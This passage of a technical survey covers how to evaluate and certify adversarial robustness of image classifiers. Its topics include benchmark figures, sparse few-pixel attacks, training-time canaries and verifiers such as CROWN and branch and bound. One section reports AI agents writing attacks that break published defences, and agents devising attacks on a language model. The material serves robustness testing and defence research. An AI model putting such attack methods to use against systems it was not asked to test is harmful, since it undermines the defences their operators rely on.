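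In the four cases where the defence was added to an existing network, the apparent gain disappeared and the defended network was slightly less robust than the original. The smooth approximation accounts for all three MeanSparse downgrades. For the neural ODE defence, it was enough to run PGD on the original network and add the resulting images to the AutoAttack results. Evaluators should run this check on every add-on, since they can do so without understanding the defence.

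AutoAttack gave no warning for MeanSparse, even though MeanSparse's scores were two to three points too high. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence when the claimed improvement is only a point or two. An adaptive attack by the defence's own developers isn't conclusive either, since Croce and colleagues cite work that broke many defences whose papers already included one.

### The current figures

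In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at 8/255 was trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. It had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse came second after its downgrade. Bunzel's 2026 VanillaBench study still lists MeanSparse first, at 75.28%, because it takes its figures from the AutoAttack column, which leaves out later attacks. The column for the best known robust accuracy is the better one to quote.

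On CIFAR-100, the leading network has 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in VanillaBench is 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. This is also an AutoAttack score for a MeanSparse network. Better attacks lowered the scores of the three MeanSparse networks in the table by 2.2 to 3.1 points, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well.

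The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly, from about 66% in 2020 to 71% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Most of the top networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000 images. The best methods are still variants of adversarial training. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### How high a grade at 8/255 can go

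Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The best network in the study took more than 10^21 operations.

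This is a very long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better training method could completely change the compute needed. But a separate experiment with people pointed to almost the same ceiling. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images. Assuming that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46% on the whole set, or about 64% on the 2,629 images alone.

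The researchers then classed an altered image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. The rest showed nothing clearly recognisable.

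The top network's robust accuracy is 26.29 points short of perfect. Invalid images, which no longer fit their labels, account for 7.27 of these points, and images that people could still recognise account for the other 19.02. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. So most of the remaining errors come from weaknesses in the network rather than from too large a budget.

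Nobody checked whether some of the 7,371 images that the network got right had also become invalid. Because the attack targeted the network, 90.46% measures how often people still see the original label, not how well human vision would withstand an attack designed to fool it. The invalid images are also specific to this network, so 79.49% is not comparable with another network's ordinary score. An evaluator can keep 8/255 for comparison with published results but give more weight to a level such as 4/255 when a verdict depends on valid images.

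Another experiment also suggests that the networks remain far from human perception. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed a chosen class, such as a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If almost every direction in image space leads to something the network calls a cat, a small change to any photograph is likely to produce such an image. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions when robust accuracy was higher, but even for the most robust networks the number stayed far above that for photographs.

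### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images without including what an ordinary network would have scored. VanillaBench supplies this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Images and budget | Average accuracy of robust models on unaltered images | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of same or similar design | Gap between ten most robust models and best ordinary model |
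|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |

The gap to the best ordinary model matters to somebody choosing what to deploy, who could use that model instead. It overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Comparing models of similar design gives a better estimate, but still an approximate one. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same design and used a related one. The ordinary networks also lacked the millions of synthetic images that many robust ones trained on, and might have scored even higher with them.

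The top CIFAR-10 network loses fairly little accuracy on unaltered images. It scores 93.68%, which is 5.82 points below the best ordinary model in VanillaBench and only 1.1 points below the undefended network that RobustBench lists for reference, which has a robust accuracy of zero. Some systems reduce the loss further by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, and one of these reaches 95.23% on unaltered images with a robust accuracy of 68.06%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the loss is large enough to rule out robust networks for many uses.

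### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks are scarce because experts have to write them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and they built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether AI agents could write such attacks. The benchmark contains 51 defences in real research code from 46 papers, and 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten as clean exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed L-infinity budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It breaks the defence if it reduces robust accuracy to less than half the accuracy on unaltered images.

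In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the final version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and several agents combined broke 37%. On the exercises, Opus 4 broke 79% and the combination 87%. Success on the exercises' clean code did not predict success on real code. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the real-world defences.

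These rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on a language model that succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

The benchmark's definition of a break is strict. An attack would have to reduce the top CIFAR-10 network from 93.68% to below 46.84%, which may be impossible, and the MeanSparse downgrades would not count as breaks. A perfect attacker might therefore score well below 100%. However, breaking one of the 51 implementations does not conclusively refute the published defence, because some of them may be simplified or poorly configured.

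An agent is a cheap additional attacker for grading. The 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An evaluator who uses one should report which model ran and when.

### Planting canaries before training

All the attacks so far start from a trained network and a set of test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, start by changing the training data. They train a reference network, use it to pick the training images that seem easiest to push into another class, and turn these images into "canaries" by replacing each label with the most likely wrong one. They then train a new network on the modified data, select the canaries whose wrong label it has learned, and use PGD to search for a small change to each image that makes the network predict the correct label.

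When canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a budget of 8/255 was enough to flip an adversarially trained network's predictions on 91.10% of the canaries it had learned, and 4/255 was enough for 61.13%. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the same network had classified correctly.

The comparison overstates the network's weakness. Restoring a canary's label means making the network give the right answer instead of the wrong label it had to memorise despite the image's appearance. Such a label is likely to be fragile for reasons that have little to do with correctly labelled photographs. The researchers' control experiment supports this. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the recovery rate was still 52.27% for randomly chosen images with random wrong labels, compared with 64.29% for the carefully chosen canaries.

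Comparisons between defences are also uncertain. The attack recovered 91.10% of the canaries learned by the network with standard adversarial training (307 of 337) and 64.29% of those learned by the TRADES network (315 of 490), although the networks' robust accuracies were close, at 51.31% and 49.79%. Because the networks learned different numbers of the 500 canaries, the two rates describe different sets of images, and the numbers recovered are nearly equal.

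The method is more useful for finding weak spots and testing certificates. Jung and Szyller also planted canaries in two networks with certified defences. A single recovery inside a certified radius would have exposed a fault in the certificate or its code. They found no such recovery, but the canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images. The audit requires the training data and at least one extra training run, so it suits developers more than outside evaluators, who usually receive a finished network.

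## Testing L0 levels by attack

An attacker with an L0 budget of k pixels has to choose which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. A CIFAR-10 image has about 5 × 10^41 possible sets of 20 pixels, before any choice of colour. PGD searches these sets poorly because it moves in small steps, and the images between two permitted images can exceed the L0 budget. For example, if two images each have 20 changed pixels in different places, the image halfway between them has 40. Under L-infinity, the image halfway between two permitted images is also permitted, so small steps can lead from one to the other.

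The gradient is also a poorer guide. It predicts how the margin would respond to a slight change in a pixel, but an L0 attacker usually pushes the pixel all the way to black, white or a saturated colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces the newest attack in this section, bounds the error of that prediction. Let g be the gradient at one pixel, v the change to its three channel values, and λ the fastest rate at which the gradient can vary as that pixel changes. Then

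|true change in margin − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂² / 2 ≤ 3λ/2.

The bound grows with the squared L2 norm of the change. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a squared norm of 3, while a PGD step that moves all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives 0.19.

The same paper reports the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of changing one more pixel. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The sign of the gradient is more useful than its size. Setting each channel to 0 or 1 according to the sign gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 12.5% by chance.

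### Searching without gradients

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities. The search keeps 400 candidate pixel changes, each made of five numbers: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values. In each round it recombines randomly chosen candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it works better. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries.

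Changing one pixel fooled three undefended CIFAR-10 networks on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of images, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 16.04%. The paper that reports these results also gives rates of 64% to 73%, but on a Kaggle version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many images are already blurred, rotated or speckled with bad pixels. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later counted successes only on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

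CornerSearch, an attack from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), first tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel. On CIFAR-10 this takes 8,192 queries, about a fifth of what differential evolution may use, and determines whether changing any single pixel to one of those colours fools the classifier. For a 224 × 224 photograph, this first phase alone takes about 400,000 queries.

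*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a random search that scales better. It starts with k random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. At every step it restores some of these pixels to their original values, changes the same number of other pixels, and queries the network once. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps many pixels early on and only one or two near the end, much as a gradient attack shrinks its step size.

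With a budget of 50 pixels (0.1% of an ImageNet photograph) and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error of two undefended networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. The best gradient attack in the comparison, a version of PGD that keeps only the k largest pixel changes, raised it to 87.0% and 81.2%. Attacks without gradients rarely beat attacks that use them, and Croce and colleagues attribute the result to the discrete structure of the L0 budget.

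Sparse-RS can also run with a budget of channel values instead of pixels. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, changing 24 pixels raised the error to 81.0%, but changing 24 channel values raised it to only 38.3%, so a reader who confuses the two counts would badly misjudge the network's robustness.

### Sparse PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse PGD (sPGD), by Zhong and Liu, uses gradients but chooses the pixels separately from their colours. It stores a possible colour change and a score for every pixel. At each step, it applies the colour changes only to the k pixels with the highest scores. It then updates the colour changes using the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and adjusts the scores to raise the loss.

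Small adjustments to the scores often leave the same k pixels selected, so the search can stall. If the selection has not changed for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, sPGD draws new random scores. On one robust network, the older PGD variant left 49.4% accuracy. Using separate colours and adjustable scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random redraws lowered it to 18.1%.

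sPGD has two versions. The projected version updates only the selected pixels' colours, and the unprojected version updates every pixel's colour, weighted by its score. Neither is stronger on every network, so Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version, the projected version and Sparse-RS in turn, for 10,000 iterations each, skipping images that an earlier attack has broken. Sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a single V100 GPU, compared with 604 minutes for CornerSearch alone.

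The three attacks complement one another. Sparse-RS did better on networks trained against L-infinity or few-pixel attacks, while sPGD did better on networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks.

### Counting the fewest changes with σ-zero

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so one run gives results for every budget. The number of changed values jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves, which leaves no slope for a gradient method to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

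Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost the full count of 1, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack lowers this sum and the margin together. Because the result still contains many tiny changes, each step also resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the network misclassifies the image and falls when it does not.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero usually beat both Sparse-RS and sPGD when all three had a budget of channel values and a short run of 1,000 steps (2,000 for Sparse-RS). It does much worse on pixel budgets. In the 2026 comparison, with 10,000 steps and a budget of 20 pixels, nine robust CIFAR-10 networks kept 19% to 37% accuracy under σ-zero, compared with 5% to 14% under sparse-AutoAttack. σ-zero uses a smooth count of changed channel values, which is no lower when three of them fall in the same pixel,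 so the attack tends to use up a pixel budget quickly. It is therefore a weak test for pixel budgets, though a good one for budgets in channel values. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar count that can treat the three channels of a pixel as one unit.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

Sparse-RS picks its swaps blindly, while sPGD accepts every step, including steps that make the attack worse. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced, uses the gradient to propose swaps and the true loss to accept or reject them. Each step works as follows:

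1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each unchanged pixel would lower the margin if it took its best extreme colour, and how much each changed pixel contributes now.
2. Draw pixels to add, with a mild preference for high estimates, and pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for low contributions. A pixel one standard deviation above average is about 1.3 times as likely as an average one to be added. On the other side, the corresponding factor is 2.7.
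3. Set each new pixel's channels to 0 or 1 by the sign of the gradient.
4. Keep the swap only if the margin falls. Until the attack accepts a swap, do not propose the same pixels again.

A simplified example from the paper shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and must hit 10 helpful ones. If the gradient does not indicate which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that makes random swaps and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps to succeed. In tests on CIFAR-10, making GRS accept every proposal weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points.

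The evaluation covered 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, with 10,000 steps for each attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 network was tested at budgets of 5 and 10 pixels, and the 11 robust ones at 20. The main budget on ImageNet was 50 pixels, with further runs at 20 and 100. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of the 18 main comparisons, and in eight it was stronger by a statistically significant margin. It was clearly weaker on one network trained against L2 attacks, which kept 6.4% accuracy under GRS and 4.7% under sparse-AutoAttack.

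If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, GRS needs the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image and sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, and the three older attacks together took 527 to 699 seconds when all three ran on every image. Sparse-AutoAttack normally skips images it has already broken, so GRS saves less time in normal use.

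GRS is still better used alongside sparse-AutoAttack than in place of it. Across all CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS broke 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, but it missed 263 that sparse-AutoAttack broke.

### The same networks at 8/255 and at 20 pixels

Five of the CIFAR-10 networks in the GRS evaluation also have L-infinity grades on RobustBench.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 20 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack | 20 pixels, GRS |
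|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al., WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Cui et al., WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Gowal et al., PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| Sehwag et al., ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| Debenedetti et al., XCiT-S12 | 90.06% | 56.14% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

The network by Wang and colleagues classifies 67.31% of images correctly at 8/255, but only 3.1% at 20 pixels. Both figures almost certainly describe the same trained network, because RobustBench lists only one WideResNet-28-10 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the paper by Wang and colleagues that the GRS evaluation cites. Zhong and Liu also tested a network of this design from that paper. Its accuracy was 92.4% on unaltered images and 5.9% under sparse-AutoAttack on the full test set. The 3.1% comes from 1,000 images,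 so the score on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4.5%, which is still far below 67.31%.

The two networks with the highest grades at 8/255 have the lowest grades at 20 pixels, but five networks are too few to establish a rule.

Training against L-infinity attacks does help against attacks that change fewer pixels. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, the Gowal network's accuracy was 44.3% at 5 pixels, 23.6% at 10 and 10.8% at 15, while an undefended network's was 5.7% at 5 pixels and 0.1% at 10. Reporting only the 20-pixel result would hide this difference.

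### Networks trained on few-pixel attacks

sPGD is fast enough to generate training examples, which makes sparse adversarial training possible. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps of it per training image, both in ordinary adversarial training (sAT) and in TRADES (sTRADES). Training with a larger budget than the test budget helped considerably. With sTRADES, robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 34.0% after training at 20 pixels, 61.7% after training at 120, and 55.5% after training at 200.

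A weak attack also inflates the grades of these networks the most. The table shows the sAT network's accuracy under the stronger version of sPGD and under Sparse-RS, as measured in the GRS evaluation.

| Pixels changed | sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

An evaluator who ran only sPGD would report 75% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, more than twice the 35% measured under Sparse-RS. The network learned to resist the attack that generated its training examples, and on this network the gradient ranks pixels worse than random. The sPGD column is itself a warning, because accuracy falls only eight points when the number of pixels grows sixfold, and it should fall far more.

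Adversarial training with fewer attack steps can fail completely. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a network with one step of sPGD instead of twenty. It correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images attacked with one-step sPGD, but sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images, so the 90.4% alone proves that the one-step attack was inadequate.

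Zhong and colleagues trace the failure to the choice of pixels. A tiny change in the network's weights can move the worst-case perturbation to entirely different pixels, which makes the training loss jump. Softer labels and a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy smooth these jumps and narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

Even sparse-AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of networks of this kind. Zhong and Liu trained one on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and it kept 61.2% accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels. When they restricted the changes to two square patches of 10 × 10 pixels, accuracy fell to 10.0%. Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so the first budget already allowed every successful patch attack. Robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore at most about 10%, and sparse-AutoAttack overstated it by about 50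 points. Zhong and Liu instead treat the drop as weakness against an unfamiliar kind of change.

The same thing happens on CIFAR-10, where two patches of 3 × 3 pixels, at most 18 in total, reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same sTRADES network from 61.7% to 46.7%. With 20 freely placed pixels, GRS lowered its accuracy only to 58.0%, and GRS and sparse-AutoAttack combined lowered it to 56.3%. Both of these scores overstate the network's robustness, probably because placing 20 separate pixels is a much larger search than placing two squares. On undefended networks the patches did slightly less damage than scattered pixels, so they can supplement the ordinary attacks but not replace them.

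### A procedure for few-pixel tests

For budgets in pixels, a sound test with current attacks would run as follows:

1. At one pixel, try all eight extreme colours at every position. Run differential evolution on the images that survive, since an intermediate colour may still work.
2. At larger budgets, run sparse-AutoAttack with 10,000 iterations per attack, then run GRS for 10,000 steps on the survivors. Without a GRS implementation, rerun Sparse-RS with a new random seed.
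3. Attack the survivors with patches that fit the budget, such as two 3 × 3 squares for 20 pixels. This is essential for any network trained on scattered-pixel attacks.
4. Round each successful image to 8-bit values, classify it again and count its changed pixels. Carry every confirmed failure over to all larger budgets.

Attacks conventionally run for 10,000 steps, but the search has often not converged by then. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving at that point. Running an early version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the sTRADES network's accuracy under attack from 58.0% to 55.3%, and the Wang network's from 3.2% to 2.5%.

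The check that takes the least compute is a second run from a different random start. In the GRS evaluation, two runs of 10,000 steps beat one run of 23,000 on nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, with fewer total steps. If the second run breaks images that the first missed, the search has not converged, and the evaluator should add runs until each new one breaks very few additional images, say fewer than five in 1,000. Agreement between runs of the same attack is still weak evidence, as the patch results show, so the runs should include different kinds of attack.

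An evaluator without access to the weights can use only black-box attacks such as Sparse-RS, and should allow for a larger error on big images. On the robust ImageNet XCiT network, with a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 40.3% after 10,000 queries, while GRS reduced it to 26.4%.

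## Certifying L-infinity levels by bounding the network

A verifier certifies an image by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds for all permitted changes. The image passes if that bound is positive, ignoring rounding errors in the verifier. Like PGD, a verifier needs the network's weights.

Most of the networks in this section consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative sums become zero. Two inputs and two such units are enough to show how verifiers differ. Let the input be (0.5, 0.4), and let

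h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  margin = h₁ − 2h₂.

On the original input, h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.7. This network is small enough to solve by hand. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin equals 3x₂ − x₁, and the attacker does best by raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the full budget, which reduces the margin to 0.7 − 4ε. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.9 − 2ε, which is higher than 0.7 − 4ε. The input is therefore robust up to ε = 0.175. At ε = 0.20 the attacker can reach (0.7, 0.2), where the margin is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1.

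### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest verifier, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have interval centres μ and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wx + b, then

new centre = Wμ + b,  new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

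At ε = 0.10, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. So h₁ is at least 0.7, h₂ is at most 0.3, and the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which certifies this budget. At ε = 0.15, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and certification fails even though the true minimum is 0.1. The interval bound is 0.7 − 6ε, which is positive only for ε below about 0.117.

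The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur together. At ε = 0.15, h₁ is lowest when x₁ = 0.35 and h₂ is highest when x₁ = 0.65, but intervals ignore that both units read the same pixel. The error also grows from layer to layer, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, describes this growth as exponential in depth.

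### Linear relaxation

CROWN keeps track of the shared pixels by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If z has the same sign for all permitted images, the unit already behaves as a straight line, either z or zero. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit is unstable, and CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),  with α between 0 and 1.

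CROWN works backwards from the margin and replaces each unit with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only a linear function of the pixels, a·x + c, is left. Its lowest value within the budget ε is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|, where x₀ is the original image.

In the example at ε = 0.15, only h₂ is unstable. Its input ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so h₂ ≤ ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting this line gives

margin ≥ −⅓x₁ + 2⅓x₂ − 0.267,

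which is 0.5 at the unaltered input and can fall by at most 0.15 × 2⅔ = 0.4. The bound is 0.1, so linear relaxation certifies a budget at which intervals fail.

Here the bound happens to equal the true minimum, because the worst input lies at z = u, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The method fails on a different margin, h₁ − h₂ − 0.45. At ε = 0.15 the true minimum of this margin is 0.05, so the input is robust, but intervals give −0.25 and linear relaxation gives −0.05, so neither certifies it. The linear bound is lowest at (0.35, 0.25), where h₂ is 0.1 but its upper line gives 0.2.

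A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the slopes α by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the tightest and slowest of the methods that give a bound without splitting the problem. α-CROWN would not help here because the margin subtracts h₂, so only the upper line matters.

### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from not knowing the sign of x₁ − x₂, and a verifier can remove it by treating the two cases separately. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second margin equals 2x₂ − 0.45, which is at least 0.05. Where x₁ < x₂, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.45, which is at least 0.15. Both bounds are positive, so they certify the input.

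Branch and bound repeats this step. It picks an unstable unit, splits the problem by the sign of that unit's input, and bounds each half again. It drops any half with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others. If it finds an adversarial example, it stops and reports the image as broken. Researchers call the method complete because it always reaches an answer given unlimited time. IBP and CROWN are incomplete because they can stop without an answer.

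Splitting helps only if the bounding method uses the split. With the original margin at ε = 0.15, plain intervals still give −0.2 in the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, because they treat h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore combines branch and bound with tuned linear bounds and includes each split in the bound calculation. In a half where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier searches for the β that gives the highest bound. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest in 2026, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

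### Why exact verification is hard

With n unstable units, branch and bound may have to examine up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty units. Better splitting avoids most of these in practice, but no known method is fast on every network, and a short construction shows why.

The construction turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a verification problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not-q or r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Give each variable one input that starts at 0.5, and set ε = 0.5, so that the attacker can choose any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Then build the margin from two kinds of terms:

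- for each clause, ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are the inputs of its three variables, with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable;
- for each input x, the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

No term can be negative, so the margin reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains something true, meaning that the inputs solve the puzzle. The network is therefore robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a fast exact verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. Since every problem in NP can be rewritten as 3-SAT, exact verification is NP-hard.

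This is a worst-case result. The difficulty for an actual network depends largely on how many units are unstable and how loose their bounds are, and training can change both.

### Training networks for certification

Adversarial training alone does not produce certifiable networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 that kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified none of the first 500 test images.

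Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. For each training image, IBP computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival, and the cross-entropy of these worst-case leads is an upper bound on the loss that any permitted attack could cause. Minimizing this upper bound narrows the network's intervals. Training usually starts with a budget of zero and raises it gradually, because wide intervals early on would make the loss very large.

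Training on intervals alone is a severe restriction. At 8/255, the IBP network of Mao and colleagues classified only 48.51% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.71% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Newer methods relax the restriction by mixing in an attack. In MTL-IBP the loss is

(1 − w) × loss under attack + w × interval loss.

SABR instead computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. Neither loss is an upper bound, so training alone does not guarantee robustness. The certificates come from running branch and bound on the trained network.

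*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which also mixes two losses. It first trains an ordinary adversarially robust network as a teacher. It then trains a student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image, while the interval loss keeps the student certifiable. The interval loss has a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma's CC-Dist also uses a teacher, but matches the internal signals of the two networks instead of their probabilities.

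### Why loose intervals train well

Training on tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though a tighter bound is closer to the loss that training ought to minimise. The explanation Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change. A common form of CROWN, for instance, sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the loss jump, which makes the gradient misleading. Interval bounds vary more smoothly. Training on them also changes the network until the intervals fit it fairly tightly, so their initial looseness matters less.

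The measured results only partly support this. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final output. On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* reports higher certified accuracy for plain IBP at 8/255 (35.28% versus 32.59%), but higher certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 (57.11% versus 55.99%).

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned CROWN-IBP and IBP more thoroughly, and CROWN-IBP's lead at 2/255 grew. It reached 60.94% certified and 76.33% clean accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. Their search could also fade out CROWN-IBP's linear bounds during training. The best settings kept much of the bounds' weight at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. So the advantage of loose intervals is clear at large budgets but not at small ones. The strongest current methods for ReLU networks still use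 plain intervals at both budgets, combined with an attack or a teacher.

### Current certified accuracy

The table includes two harder image collections. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and downscaled ImageNet is the full collection reduced to the same size. "Retuned" marks results published by Kaulen and colleagues in August 2026.

| Images and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
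|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% |
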